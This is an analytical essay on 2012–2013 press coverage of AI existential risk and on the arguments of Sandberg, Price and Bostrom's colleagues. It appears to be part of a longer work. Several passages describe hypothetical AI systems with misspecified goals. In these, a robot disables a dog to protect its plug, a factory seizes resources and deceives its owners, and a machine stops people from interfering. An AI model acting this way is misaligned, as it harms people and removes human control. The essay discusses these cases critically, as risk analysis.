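The coverage conveyed the idea of indifferent machines better than the headlines suggest. io9's *A robot overlord's most dangerous quality is not necessarily malevolence* was entirely about this idea. Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* said in its first sentence that the centre was for "Terminator studies", but later quoted Price on intelligences that are "simply indifferent to us". Millman, in *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines*, wrote of a "Terminator-style threat" but then included Price's comparison with gorillas and his caveat about uncertainty.

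Quoting Price didn't always prevent misleading coverage. Grist printed his "not malicious" line just after telling readers that robots "might try to wipe us out". The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) followed the BBC but left the line out and wrote of "evil machines". TechRadar's *Super brains to guard against robot apocalypse* turned Price's "this century or next" into a warning that AI might annihilate everyone within two centuries. Price was estimating when machines would become smarter than people, and he gave no date for extinction.

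The coverage distorted the centre's other subjects most. The university had not ranked any threats, but Fox News listed the "four greatest threats" to humanity as AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. SiliconANGLE used the same phrase for the BBC's list, a different four that did not include AI, although its article was about the "Terminator" threat.

Martin Rees, the centre's most famous founder, did not share the headlines' focus on AI. When Brooke Gladstone asked him on WNYC's *On the Media* which existential risk he thought least likely, he replied, "I hope the runaway computer catastrophe is no probability, but I don't know." The project manager of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote in the LessWrong thread that biological risks worried Rees most. In a longer interview with io9, Rees declined to single out any technology.

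Even that careful interview contained a slip. io9 began by saying that Rees gave humanity about a 50% chance of surviving until the next century. When io9 asked whether his odds had changed, Rees said they were about the same, but he described the danger as something that would "significantly set back civilization", which could happen without human extinction.

One LessWrong reader counted film references in the 16 news stories linked in a thread on the site. Eight had a picture from the *Terminator* series and 11 mentioned it in the text. Only New Scientist's story, *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012), had no such picture and no mention of HAL or Arnold Schwarzenegger. It named robots that escape human control as one danger among several. The 16 stories may not represent all the coverage, but the Terminator references clearly weren't limited to one or two newspapers.

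### Sandberg's silliness heuristic

Anders Sandberg collected the headlines on Practical Ethics, an Oxford philosophy blog, and tried to explain what such coverage does to a subject. A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Sandberg used "silliness heuristic" for the habit of judging a message by its surface and dismissing it with "oh, that's just silly!" before considering what it says. He distinguished four kinds of silliness:

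- Epistemic silliness belongs to claims that look like obvious nonsense, offend common sense, seem extremely improbable or lack credible experts and evidence.
- Practical silliness belongs to claims that would make no difference to the listener, whether true or false.
- Social silliness comes from a link with low-status people or ideas, or simply the wrong image, so that anyone who considers the claim risks looking foolish.
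- Political silliness belongs to claims that have few supporters, that violate something people hold sacred, or that seem harmful to discuss at all.

In principle, a low probability or a lack of evidence is a good reason to ignore a claim. Sandberg complained that people rarely work out the probability and often mention the missing experts only to end the discussion. When a blog reader asked how this differed from the "absurdity heuristic", Sandberg answered that the older term mainly covers epistemic reasons for dismissing a claim and misses the practical, social and political ones.

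A sensible argument also looks silly by association when it appears next to a Terminator. Sandberg compared the reaction to the disgust that makes people call a practice immoral without thinking about it. He accepted that this reaction filters out a lot of nonsense. But it relies on past experience, and nobody has experience of an unprecedented technology.

He then described how a media image sustains itself. Journalists report whatever grabs attention, such as the contrast between staid old Cambridge and the wild future threats it studies. They choose images their readers already know, so they illustrate automation gone wrong with the Terminator even when the researchers have explained that they mean something else. Newsrooms copy one another, and each copy distorts the story a little more. The public, including other journalists, then learns about the subject from these stories, and the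 process repeats.

Much of this fits what happened. Journalists readily used the familiar image in the 16 stories, and the trail from Price to the BBC to SiliconANGLE shows copying. The last stage is harder to confirm because nobody compared readers' beliefs about AI before and after the coverage.

Sandberg was gloomy about what researchers could do. They could be so boring that no newspaper would bother to misrepresent them, and he suggested "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions" as a bland name for the field. But then the public and grant-makers wouldn't care either. They could talk only to important people, who have the same biases and often worry more about looking foolish. They could play down anything radical, but they would lose the most valuable part of the research and try to silence colleagues who mentioned it. The best method, he thought, was to show good judgement on ordinary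 questions and lead people gradually from one sensible step to the next. This doesn't fit into a sound bite, and he warned that it may take a lifetime or more.

### What the heuristic can't settle

The silliness heuristic explains why people might dismiss AI risk without thinking, but it gives no reason to believe in the risk, because people laugh at false claims too. Sandberg contrasted an asteroid that might hit the Earth with the danger of somebody summoning demons. Most people would fund astronomers to study the asteroid if experts disagreed about it, but almost nobody would fund demonologists, even though they could complain about the silliness heuristic in the same words as Sandberg.

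Sandberg relied on disagreement among experts to place AI nearer the asteroid than the demons, though he admitted there was reason to doubt their expertise. He proposed putting more effort into checking a claim the more likely it is to be true, the more it would matter if true, and the more work checking it now would save later. This is sensible advice, but it does not establish how likely an AI catastrophe is.

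In his replies to readers, Sandberg considered how small a risk must be before it can be ignored. A yearly risk below one in 7 billion would cause less than one expected death a year, even if it threatened everyone alive in 2012. Showing that a risk is that small takes three or four independent arguments, each 99.9% certain (strictly four, because three would all be wrong one time in a billion). Independent arguments are hard to find because people who share an assumption tend to be wrong together. Sandberg added that concern for future generations might push the cut-off far lower, which brings back the problem with tiny probabilities.

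His account also makes the researchers look more like victims than they were. The project manager at his own institute, who had no official role in the centre but was in touch with its founders, wrote on LessWrong that the centre had run a deliberate and well-orchestrated "media splash" campaign. He also complained that the more controversial statements in the Sunday Times were the journalist's own. But the university had sent out a release about extinction, Pandora's box and the last invention, so the excited headlines shouldn't have surprised it much.

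The press might have written about robots even if the centre's release had been duller. In *Hold the presses*, the Cambridge roboticist Iida described a later day at the BBC when he had 14 radio interviews scheduled about his own research. He later thought that the story had gained most of its momentum from people's fear of "the rise of machines". This is one man's impression, but he was not promoting a centre on existential risk.

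The Terminator pictures did not make everyone dismiss the centre. Rees told Gladstone that a big newspaper article had brought a "generally positive response", which amazed him. He said that robots from films gave the story "all the ingredients" it needed. Rees agreed with Gladstone's suggestion that the press cares more about the size of a disaster than its likelihood, and took this as a reason to have academics work out which risks are serious. He also hoped to "exert a bit of propaganda". If he was right about the response, the ridicule came with attention that a careful paper on intelligence excursions would not have received.

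### Jokes and objections

Some responses only mocked the project. Grist joked that films about killer robots would soon count as documentaries, and that the robots would kill Price first, out of frustration that they couldn't pronounce "Huw". A commenter on Techdirt's *Cambridge Proposes New Centre To Study Ways Technology May Make Humans Extinct* (2012) imagined a researcher asking a computer whether humans had become superfluous and being told "Not yet, slave." BioEdge's *Universal bereavement, an inspiring achievement* compared the project to Tom Lehrer's cheerful song about nuclear annihilation, "without the humour".

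Other sceptics gave reasons. Dice's *Cambridge University vs. Skynet* (Skynet is the computer system that controls the Terminators) pointed out that Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones, could barely find film times without making a hilarious mistake. This was a fair description of AI in 2012, but the founders were talking about this century or the next. A reader of Slashdot's *Cambridge University To Open "Terminator Center" To Study Threat From AI* thought AI the least likely of the four threats to kill everyone, "seeing as it doesn't exist". Another reader said that a giant rock from space was more dangerous than all four. In his radio interview, Rees said that asteroids are no more likely to hit the Earth now than in the time of the Neanderthals, while people keep creating new dangers for themselves.

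A Slashdot reader also explained the goal specification problem better than most of the newspapers did, by describing two AI researchers arguing about how to make a machine friendly. The first would reward the machine whenever it saw a human smile. The second replied that it would get rid of the people and keep photographs of smiling faces, which smile more reliably. The first objected that a clever machine could surely tell a person from a photograph. The second agreed, but said nobody had told the machine that the difference was important. The machine in this example does something terrible without being stupid or malicious.

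Carr turned the founders' favourite comparison, between humans and gorillas, against them. Gorillas have had no luck influencing humans, with whom they share an evolutionary history, so he asked why people should expect to influence a far stranger intelligence that doesn't care about them. His joke is a good objection to any plan to negotiate with a superintelligence after it exists, but the centre meant to start work before anyone had built one.

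An English professor who studies superheroes made a less obvious complaint in *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, a mock letter to the centre published by The Hooded Utilitarian. He asked why the centre's founders and the writers on its reading list talked about technology as a species. Their talk of competing with machines, merging with them and losing our humanity reminded him of nineteenth-century fears about racial mixing and replacement. He accepted that the technologies might be as harmful as the founders feared, but objected to describing them in terms of evolution. His objection is fair to the gorilla comparison, which invites readers to picture AI as a rival tribe. The argument about badly chosen goals doesn't depend on that picture, as the example of the smiling photographs shows.

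In net.wars' *Robot wars* (2012), the technology journalist Wendy Grossman was glad that somebody was thinking about these risks, but asked why everyone had focused on robots. A radio discussion that week had concentrated on killer robots, although she considered synthetic biology a much more immediate danger. Her theory was that people instinctively think things that move by themselves are more intelligent than things that stay put. She wrote that a robot vacuum cleaner seems cleverer than a modern dishwasher but isn't. If she is right, a picture of a walking robot will attract attention even from people who have never seen *The Terminator*, and Sandberg's account of shared culture is incomplete.

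Grossman did think killer machines were a real threat, but she meant weapons that required no superintelligence. Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic had just called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because such weapons could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. She argued that the danger begins before weapons become fully autonomous. An operator with only seconds to decide will usually approve whatever the machine recommends, so having a human in charge offers less protection than people hope.

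## Huw Price in the New York Times, January 2013

Two months after the Terminator headlines, Price made the case himself in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, which ran in The Stone on 27 January 2013. Without mentioning any films, he told how he came to worry about AI, gave a three-step argument, and ended with a plea about seat belts.

### The man in the taxi

The essay opens with Jaan Tallinn's remark about cancer and heart disease, which he made while sharing a taxi with Price in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Price joked that he would not have been surprised to hear such gloom from the driver. But Tallinn had spent his career with computers and now spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds. *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) includes a plainer account from Price. The two were on their way to a conference dinner, and when Price realised he was sitting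 beside a founder of Skype, he thought "I'd better talk to him".

The story presents Tallinn as worried and Price as a curious passenger, so a reader who finds the worry odd starts out in Price's position. Price wrote that he hadn't yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was that day. He added in brackets that Tallinn wasn't always so pessimistic either, a qualification missing from the opening. He said his own role was to be a catalyst between Tallinn and Martin Rees, two activists who already cared about the dangers of technology.

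Price also joked about his own lack of expertise. A Cambridge zoologist had told him that designer bacteria were the real worry and that AI risk seemed far-fetched. The zoologist then admitted to not being an expert, and added that even experts do little better than chance in many areas. That remark sits awkwardly in an essay that begins with Tallinn's credentials. If experts do that badly, his career shouldn't count for much, and Skype had little to do with machine intelligence anyway. Ten years later, Price's first rule for handling new risks was to listen to experts, "insofar as you can tell who they are". The taxi ride explains why he started paying attention to AI risk, but it is weak evidence that the risk deserved attention. The argument that follows doesn't depend on it.

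### Mount Fuji

Price summed up his argument in three propositions. The first is that human intelligence is contingent, meaning it could easily have turned out differently. Evolution had to produce a brain that fits through a birth canal, survives a mobile life in a hazardous environment and runs on something like 1,000 calories a day. (The brain actually uses about 20 watts, which is closer to 400 calories a day and strengthens his point.) Evolution also had to work by small changes to existing animals. Engineers don't have these limits, so a computer can fill a warehouse and use as much electricity as a town. Chalmers had likewise thought it unlikely that human brains come near the limits of what physics allows.

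The second proposition is that this accident is nonetheless essential to people. A woman's native language depends on where she happened to grow up, yet she would be hard to recognise without it. Price thought that intelligence makes human beings who they are and accounts for their success compared with other species.

The third is that technology will probably let people bypass the biological limits, either by altering their own minds or by building machines with comparable abilities.

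He connected the three with an image of Mount Fuji. In his image, humanity has lived on the same volcano for hundreds of generations. Its height stands for the intelligence that lets people dominate the surrounding country, and its shape for the kind of intelligence they have. Neither has changed much in many thousands of years. AI could be "a kind of artificial vulcanism" that reshapes Fuji or creates new mountains, perhaps higher ones, in shapes that nobody can now imagine.

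This is a better picture than the graph in the 2012 essay, which showed human ability as a flat bar for computers to cross. A mountain has a shape as well as a height, so it leaves room for minds that differ from human ones in kind. Biologists use a similar picture to explain why evolution gets stuck. Evolution can only move uphill in small steps, so it may stop on a low summit even if much higher ones exist, whereas a designer can start somewhere else.

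But the mountain doesn't explain everything Price wanted it to. He said that the human brain has barely changed, yet modern science has made people more dominant than ever. Something other than the brain must account for the difference, presumably writing, schools, trade and stored knowledge. Price allowed in brackets that cultural inheritance "may well play a role too", but this understates its importance. A modern physicist alone in a forest would have little power. A machine as clever as one person might therefore be about as powerful as one person, at least at first. But it could read all of that stored knowledge, and its owners could run thousands of copies.

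Price's landscape also has nobody living on the second volcano. A new volcano next to Fuji takes nothing away from the people on the first one unless it erupts. Any other danger would come from inhabitants of the new mountain who wanted the same valley.

### Judging intelligence by what it does

Price knew that readers would mostly object to the third proposition. Some would point to AI's poor record and others to a deep difference between minds and computers. Still others would complain that nobody knows what intelligence is.

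He answered the last group as a pragmatist, a philosopher who explains an idea by its practical role. "Don't think about what intelligence is, think about what it does," he wrote. His rough answer was that it lets humans control their environment much better than any other species can. The question is then whether machines could do that better still, and people can ask it without using the word "intelligence". Price stood by this answer four or five years later in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing extreme technological risk*, an interview in which he recalled giving it to people who asked how he could set up a centre on the future of intelligence without a definition. He told them that the word refers to whatever is responsible for humans being able to do all the things that gorillas and chimpanzees can't.

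Chalmers had similarly stipulated that, for his argument, intelligence depends only on behaviour. A system with superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it is conscious, so the philosopher John Searle's doubts about machine minds don't affect the argument.

I think the move works against a critic who only wants a definition.

Price's argument works less well against a critic who asks what "control" means. Price warned that this critic would be in a weak position, because machines already control things such as cars. But a thermostat controls things too, and a machine could get better and better at keeping a room at 20 degrees without coming near what people have done to whole continents.

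In the same reply, Price addressed the supposed difference between minds and computers by asking why computers would need to write philosophy or appreciate the sublime. He wrote that people who worry about AI often fear "dumb optimizers", machines with simple goals such as producing IKEA furniture. Such a machine might work out that it could make vastly more furniture by taking over resources that people need to survive. Price noted that nobody expects a furniture factory to do philosophy, and he didn't see why that should make it less dangerous.

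Price was right that a machine can lack many human gifts and still be a threat. But the factory in his example can be dumb only in its goal. The people who need those resources will try to keep them, so the factory has to understand supply chains and money, and probably how to deceive its owners. The example depends on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a brilliant planner can have a silly goal, but Price never stated that thesis. A reader who believes computers will never understand people can reasonably reply that somebody will switch the factory off.

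### Two blows

Price also had a more direct answer. He wrote that nature's tricks "are all there for our inspection", mostly in "the glop inside our skulls", and that anyone who understands how the brain produces intelligence will understand how to do it artificially, at least in principle. He admitted that this might not get anyone past the human level, because biology might have hit some fundamental maximum, and that working out how the brain does it might be beyond us for the foreseeable future. But he asked readers whether they would bet their grandchildren on that.

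Chalmers had argued at greater length that the brain is a machine, that people will one day be able to emulate it, and that an emulation that behaves like a person is a human-level AI. He also answered critics such as Roger Penrose, who thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. If it does, Chalmers said, engineers could build a machine that uses those processes too.

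The argument's weak point is the phrase "in principle", because being able to inspect the glop doesn't mean knowing how it works. Biologists published the wiring of a tiny worm with 302 nerve cells in 1986, and by 2013 nobody could reproduce the worm's behaviour on a computer. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells.

One AI researcher picked out this passage within days. In *Is AI scary?*, Dechter (2013) wrote that he was "not remotely worried". He had been toiling for many months on an AI algorithm with an evolutionary element, and thought this made his pessimism about AI informed (he noted that Price would call it optimism). His experience is decent evidence that progress would be slow, but much weaker evidence about whether the kind of AI Price had in mind is possible, which is the question Price's remark about a blow to the head addresses.

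With the "blow from below" argument, Price asked sceptics how far AI could get along evolution's path to human intelligence, such as to the level of our fish ancestors or the early mammals. Wherever they draw the line, they have to say what biology did next that no machine could ever do. Price had no idea what a good answer would be. The challenge is hard because evolution moved in such small steps that any line looks arbitrary. A sceptic in 2013 might have answered that no machine could hold a conversation, and would have had to withdraw that answer within ten years.

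There is no single answer to how far up the mountain machines are, because they haven't gained abilities in the same order as animals did. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but in 2013 no robot could cross a wood as well as a squirrel.

Both arguments count against people who say "never", but like the examples of birds and brains in the 2012 essay, they don't show how soon machines might catch up. Price gave no date, but he saw no good reason to believe that intelligence won't escape from the head "in time scales we could reasonably care about". Chalmers thought that the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms and that nobody had come close, which is a reason to be unsure about both early and late dates.

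### From change to harm

If all three propositions are true, the most important fixed point in human life starts to move, and Price concluded that it would no longer be "business as usual". He wasn't sure who "we" would be. People might live on in a world run by machines, extend their own minds, or turn into something posthuman. He conceded that these options weren't well formulated.

Price's propositions support the claim that a very large and unpredictable change is coming, but he needed another premise to conclude that the change would be harmful. Chalmers thought an intelligence explosion might bring a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty, and also that it might bring an end to the human race. Price's propositions are compatible with both.

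It also matters which part of the second proposition is in danger. A higher mountain elsewhere would threaten human control but leave people as they are, while reshaping Fuji would change who people are but might leave them more powerful than ever. Many people would dread one and welcome the other. In the later interview, Price distinguished extinction with no successor from a future in which enhanced humans, or machines that people might think of as their children, take over. He said a person could worry about all of these, none of them, or only some.

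The furniture factory is the 2013 essay's only example of something going wrong, and it gets a few sentences. In the interview with the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Price added examples of badly specified goals. One was King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and then could not eat. Price said that an AI is in effect a machine for maximising some complicated function of many variables. It may find a way to do so that changes another variable, one that its makers never mentioned because it was too obvious, such as the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere. He also borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a floor-cleaning robot disables the family dog because the dog keeps threatening to pull out the robot's plug.

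This premise makes the essay's argument much stronger, because without it the essay suggests only that the future would be strange. The Mount Fuji example shows how machines could become powerful, and the Midas example shows how their power could do harm without malice.

Price's stated conclusion was cautious enough to hold despite the gap. He saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that humanity would come through the transition in reasonable shape, a claim about the evidence that people with very different expectations can accept. A reader who thinks the transition has a 60% chance of happening this century, and a 5% chance of going badly if it does, puts the overall risk at 3%. Another reader, who thinks it has only a 20% chance of happening but a 50% chance of going badly if it does, puts the risk at 10%. Neither has compelling grounds for confidence. Price later called the risk "certainly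 non negligible" and guessed that it was somewhere from zero to 10%, although that range includes negligible risks.

One could also say that there are no compelling grounds for confidence that things would go badly, and people could have said the same about railways or electricity. Price's best reply is his second proposition. People coped with earlier inventions by being the cleverest things around. Railways didn't change that, but AI might. This is a good reason to treat AI as a special case, and it is the most valuable idea in the essay.

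Price wanted an organisation in which gifted people would try "to shift some probability from the bad side to the good". He didn't say how much to spend or whether to slow AI down.

### Seat belts and grandchildren

The essay ends by returning to the car ride. Tallinn had compared this kind of work to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even though accidents are rare and the belt occasionally makes things worse. This was an informal version of the precaution argument, which Price did not spell out as a rule until 2023. Price added that many people don't buckle up in taxis, because they are optimists, think caution isn't cool, or, if they are sufficiently English, don't want to hurt the driver's feelings.

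The comparison works best here because it explains, without insulting anyone, how sensible people can neglect a risk even when they have no argument for doing so. Sandberg's "social silliness" is a less friendly term for the same idea.

The seat belt is a poor analogy for what the Cambridge centre would do. A seat belt helps once a crash has begun, which would be too late in the case of extinction. Manufacturers have also tested belts in thousands of crashes, while nobody in 2013 had an equivalent for AI to test. And a passenger can buckle up alone, but nobody can protect himself alone from a machine that uses up the oxygen. Price and his colleagues wanted to influence how AI was developed, which is more like changing how the car is driven.

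Price then wrote that humanity's fate is in the hands of "a very large and poorly organized committee" that is steering a fast vehicle through unfamiliar terrain, with all the children in the back. Thrill-seeking grandparents may have little to lose, he added, but they should encourage the kids to buckle up. The ending is touching but slightly muddled, because if the committee is about to drive off a cliff, the children need somebody to take the wheel. Price used a better car analogy in the later interview. He said the designers of a self-driving car know that it should go safely from A to B, but with AI "we don't know where B is".

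Price twice answered a doubt by asking whether readers would bet their grandchildren on it. The question is effective because saying yes sounds monstrous. But people take a very small risk with their grandchildren's lives whenever they drive them to school. They need to know how small the risk is and what they get in return, and Price's question steers them away from asking.

### What readers made of it

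Members of the forum LessWrong, who had discussed these ideas for years, welcomed the essay. The person who started the thread *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* found nothing in it that was new to the site, but thought it interesting that the subject was getting more mainstream attention. Another reader put it "miles ahead" of nearly every similar article because Price understood that an AI can be dangerous without malice, and was delighted that he had left out the Terminator and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Press coverage in November had included such references, but Price wrote this text himself.

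LessWrong readers also recognised Price's reply about intelligence as what they call "tabooing", or banning a disputed word so that people have to say what they mean. One pointed out that Chalmers's argument doesn't need the word "intelligence" either. It needs only some capacity that amplifies itself, that people can build into machines to a greater degree than they have it themselves, and that is linked to something people care about. These conditions are more demanding than Price's test, because a machine that is good at controlling the environment isn't necessarily good at improving itself. Another reader remarked that the furniture factory was the new "Clippy", the forum's nickname for a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

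One member objected that machine intelligence couldn't escape from biology, because machines evolve cumulatively just as animals do and so would themselves be biological. Someone replied that people don't normally use the word "biological" this way. The reply seems right, but the dispute makes no difference to Price's argument, because the size of a data centre isn't limited by the birth canal, whether or not we call it biological.

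Forum members were much less happy with the comments under the essay on the Times website. They complained that the commenters had missed the point and repeated stock thoughts, and that other readers were voting the nonsense up. They urged one another to reply. One drafted a long comment and asked for edits, while another left a short note about Bostrom's institute and the Singularity Institute, a Californian group that worked on AI risk. These were complaints by believers about people who disagreed with them, so they are a poor guide to what Times readers in general thought.

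Bioethics sites repeated smaller parts of the essay. *Technology and existential risk* (2013), a blog post published the day after the essay, repeated Price's definition of existential risk. BioEdge reduced the column to the warning that people "may become irrelevant" if machines are more competent than they are. That is much milder than failing to survive, and it omits both the volcano and the factory.

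In April 2015 Price told Hebden that there had been "a very big change in attitude" and that AI risk was far more mainstream than it had been two years before. He gave part of the credit to his centre, which had filled its advisory board with extremely well-respected people, including Stephen Hawking, to counter any impression of flakiness. Nobody can say how much the essay contributed, especially since Bostrom's book had come out in the meantime.

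## Nick Bostrom interviewed by Ross Andersen, 2012–2013

Nick Bostrom reached many general readers in 2012 and 2013 through the journalist Ross Andersen, who interviewed him for two magazines. The Atlantic published their first conversation on 6 March 2012, five months before Price and Tallinn's essay. Andersen (2012) asked about human extinction in general, and AI came up only briefly. Aeon published Andersen's long essay *Omens* (Andersen, 2013) a month after Price's column in the New York Times. *Omens* describes a week in Oxford with Bostrom and his colleagues, and treats AI as the main danger.

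### People who don't exist yet

Andersen began the Atlantic interview by objecting that money spent on improbable disasters could help people who are suffering now. Bostrom asked him to suppose that future people count as much as present people, just as nobody becomes less valuable by moving to Africa or the moon. "A human life is a human life," he said. He argued that humanity might last for billions of years and settle billions of solar systems, in which case nearly everyone who could ever live is still to come. If future generations matter in proportion to their numbers, even a very small cut in the risk of losing them would outweigh ending poverty or curing malaria. In his academic paper that year, Bostrom wrote that many theories of value imply this.

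Bostrom's comparison with distance supports less than he needed. A woman who moves to Africa exists before and after the move, but if humanity dies out this century, the people of the year 3000 will never exist to miss anything. Someone can believe that poisoning a person in 3000 is just as wrong as poisoning a person next door, and still see no duty to make sure there are any people in 3000. Bostrom also needed the claim that extra happy lives make the world better in themselves, which philosophers deeply disagree about. He said "suppose", so he wasn't claiming to have proved it.

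A lot depends on this claim. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) expected at least 100 trillion future lives even if humanity stays on Earth. That is fewer than in Bostrom's paper, but it still makes a one-in-a-million cut in the risk worth 100 million lives. If only the 7 billion people alive in 2012 count, the same cut saves 7,000 lives, which is well worth doing but wouldn't make it a higher priority than fighting malaria. Expected numbers can also mislead, because a 1% chance of 10,000 trillion future lives and a 99% chance of none also averages out at 100 trillion.

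Later in the interview, though, Andersen mentioned expert estimates that put the total existential risk for this century at 10–20%. At those odds, people have reason enough to act even if they care only about themselves and their children, not about trillions of unborn people. Bostrom's opening argument is needed mainly if the risk is tiny, and readers who rejected its moral premise might have stopped before reaching his explanation of why the risk could be large.

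Bostrom compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white and grey balls, but one day they may draw a black one, a discovery that causes disaster, and they have no good way of putting it back. Nuclear weapons happen to require rare materials such as highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asked where civilisation would be if anyone could make one by baking sand in a microwave oven. If each major discovery had a 1% chance of being a black ball, 20 discoveries would bring an 18% chance of disaster. Nobody knows the real percentage, and a long run of white balls is compatible with many different percentages.

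Bostrom treated AI as one of several possible black balls. He first mentioned machine intelligence together with nanotechnology, as something that might lead to new weapons, which is a different risk from a machine with badly chosen goals. When Andersen asked which technology worried him most, Bostrom began with synthetic biology, because anyone could download the genetic sequence of smallpox or the 1918 flu and the machines that print DNA were improving. AI was a worry for "the longer run". He said his institute was working on the control problem, which is how to keep a machine more intelligent than humans safe and friendly to them, but he didn't explain why this might be hard.

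Much of the interview was about stranger topics, such as the doomsday argument, in which a person reasons as if she were a random member of the whole human race, past and future. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so she is roughly the 100 billionth. If the human race will total either 200 billion or 200 trillion people, and both seem equally likely beforehand, her chance of being in that position is 1,000 times higher with the smaller total. She should therefore be about 99.9% sure that the total is 200 billion. Bostrom emphasised that he was "not at all sure" the argument is valid. He also explained why people might be living in a computer simulation. A reader who first heard of AI risk in this interview could easily have taken it for another puzzle of this kind.

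Bostrom did not want to stop technological progress. He said that never developing the technology to fundamentally improve human life would itself be an existential catastrophe, and that slowing it down is "a very hard lever to pull".

Bostrom complained that Hollywood's AI disasters suffer from "good story bias". A film needs a hero and an evil enemy, and the humans usually win, so audiences see only the disasters that make good films. He repeated the point two years later when Oxford University Press (2014) asked whether superintelligence would be like *Terminator*. In The Atlantic, he advised thinking about extinction "not in terms of vivid scenarios, but rather in more abstract terms".

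### From dinosaur bones to AI

Andersen did not take this advice in Aeon. His essay, which the magazine now lists as *Will humans be around in a billion years or a trillion*, opens in 1676 with Robert Plot, an Oxford professor who received a huge piece of thigh bone from a local quarry. Plot thought it came from a giant who had died in the biblical flood, but it belonged to a dinosaur called Megalosaurus. Andersen met Bostrom at the Oxford museum that displays a Megalosaurus skeleton, and he returns to it at the end. In between, he describes grey skies and Gothic spires, and reports Bostrom's remark that the city's gloom is perfect for thinking dark thoughts over hot tea.

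Visitors can go and look at the bone, which makes extinction feel real. Andersen added that 99% of the species that ever lived on Earth are gone. The fossil is good evidence that species die out, but it isn't evidence about computers. An asteroid probably killed the dinosaurs, and Andersen went on to argue that asteroids are not the problem.

Andersen dismissed the natural dangers first. No nearby star looks likely to explode before the Sun swallows the Earth. Astronomers watch for asteroids and could nudge one off course, perhaps by painting it white so that sunlight pushes on it harder. The Toba supervolcano may have reduced humanity to a few thousand breeding pairs about 70,000 years ago, but people are now too numerous and too spread out for a volcano to kill them all. Andersen then turned to human inventions. He doubted that a nuclear war would send enough soot into the upper atmosphere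 to cause extinction, because Kuwait's oil fires burned for ten months and sent little smoke that high. He was more worried about engineered microbes, and then discussed AI at much greater length.

This order wrongly suggests that AI held up as a danger under the same test as the others. Andersen checked asteroids against telescope surveys and nuclear winter against the Kuwait oil fires, but there was nothing to check AI against. He wrote that the risks that keep Bostrom up at night are those with no geological case studies and no human track record of survival. This lack of evidence is a reason not to feel safe, but it doesn't show that AI is more dangerous than a risk people have measured.

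Andersen's Aeon piece gives AI more attention than his earlier Atlantic interview with Bostrom, partly because Bostrom's own work had shifted toward it. Bostrom told him that he had begun a book on near-term existential risks early in 2012, but the chapter on AI grew so long that he moved it to a separate document and started there instead. The Future of Humanity Institute's press list reflects the same change. It lists the earlier piece as *The Atlantic. Interviewed about existential risks* (2015) and describes the Aeon piece as about "the possibility of human extinction and artificial intelligence".

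The dinosaurs and distant stars probably come more from Andersen than from Bostrom. The notes for the Futurology podcast episode *A Cosmic Voyage Through Deep Time with Ross Andersen and Grant Slater* describe him as a writer on the "sublime and scary implications" of deep time and list another of his Aeon essays.

### Bostrom's colleagues do most of the talking

Andersen directly quotes Bostrom on AI only once in the essay, in the remark about the growing chapter. Daniel Dewey supplied most of the argument. He had studied robotics and computer science at Carnegie Mellon and worked as a software engineer at Google, where he read academic papers on AI at night. He sent Bostrom an unsolicited paper on the motives of intelligent machines, and a year later he had a job at FHI. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician by training, said that only a tiny difference in intelligence separates humans from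 chimpanzees.

Andersen asked Dewey how anyone knows that the human brain isn't the upper limit of intelligence. Dewey answered that brains are good at the thinking needed for "running around the savannah throwing spears" and terrible at probability.

He said the ancient Greeks knew about heredity, limited resources, reproduction and death, which was all they needed to discover natural selection, yet it took people thousands of years to put these facts together. A machine designed to draw inferences could do it much faster.

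Dewey was probably right that brains are not the limit, but slow thinking wasn't the only cause of the delay. The Greeks did not know how old the Earth is, and they had no good fossil record. Plot had a dinosaur bone and misidentified it, partly because he had no similar bones to compare it with, and a faster mind would have needed those bones too.

Andersen also asked about the team of Toronto computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, which had just made a breakthrough in machine learning. Dewey called such research important but said that "the really impressive stuff" was hidden away in AI journals. He gave the example of a program that had learned to play a version of Pac-Man without knowing the rules. Hinton's methods turned out to matter far more. When Andersen asked whether AI was the most severe threat in the near term, Dewey said he wasn't sure and called it "a hypothesis we are holding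 lightly".

### A hurricane, heroin and some ants

Andersen warned readers not to predict an AI's behaviour by picturing "a super-smart version of yourself". Empathy limits what most people will do to get what they want, but he described it as a product of evolution and culture, not an essential part of intelligence. This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, although Andersen presented it as settled and didn't say whose view it was.

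Andersen then reported Bostrom's advice to think of an AI as a force of nature, "like a star system or a hurricane", which is strong but indifferent. This comparison removes the hatred that readers knew from films, but it also leaves out planning, because a hurricane doesn't look for ways around people's defenses. Andersen partly corrected this by comparing AI to a chess program, which ruthlessly picks whatever moves will win but has no power beyond the board. An AI that chooses its actions in the physical world can affect much more, so people need to be very specific about its goal.

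Andersen gave human happiness as an example of a badly specified goal. A machine might treat happiness as a matter of body chemistry and flood everyone's blood with non-lethal doses of heroin. It might also predict that people would object, and take steps to stop them from interfering. Andersen did not attribute any of this to a researcher. The example suits a magazine because the goal sounds kind and readers can see what has gone wrong without knowing any computer science.

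The comparison to ants came from Dewey. He said that "the strong realisation of most motivations is incompatible with human existence", because a machine with a big project might take the Earth apart for materials, giving people no more thought than builders give to the roots and ant colonies under a new building. Stephen Hawking made a similar comparison between people and less intelligent beings in 2015, according to Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017).

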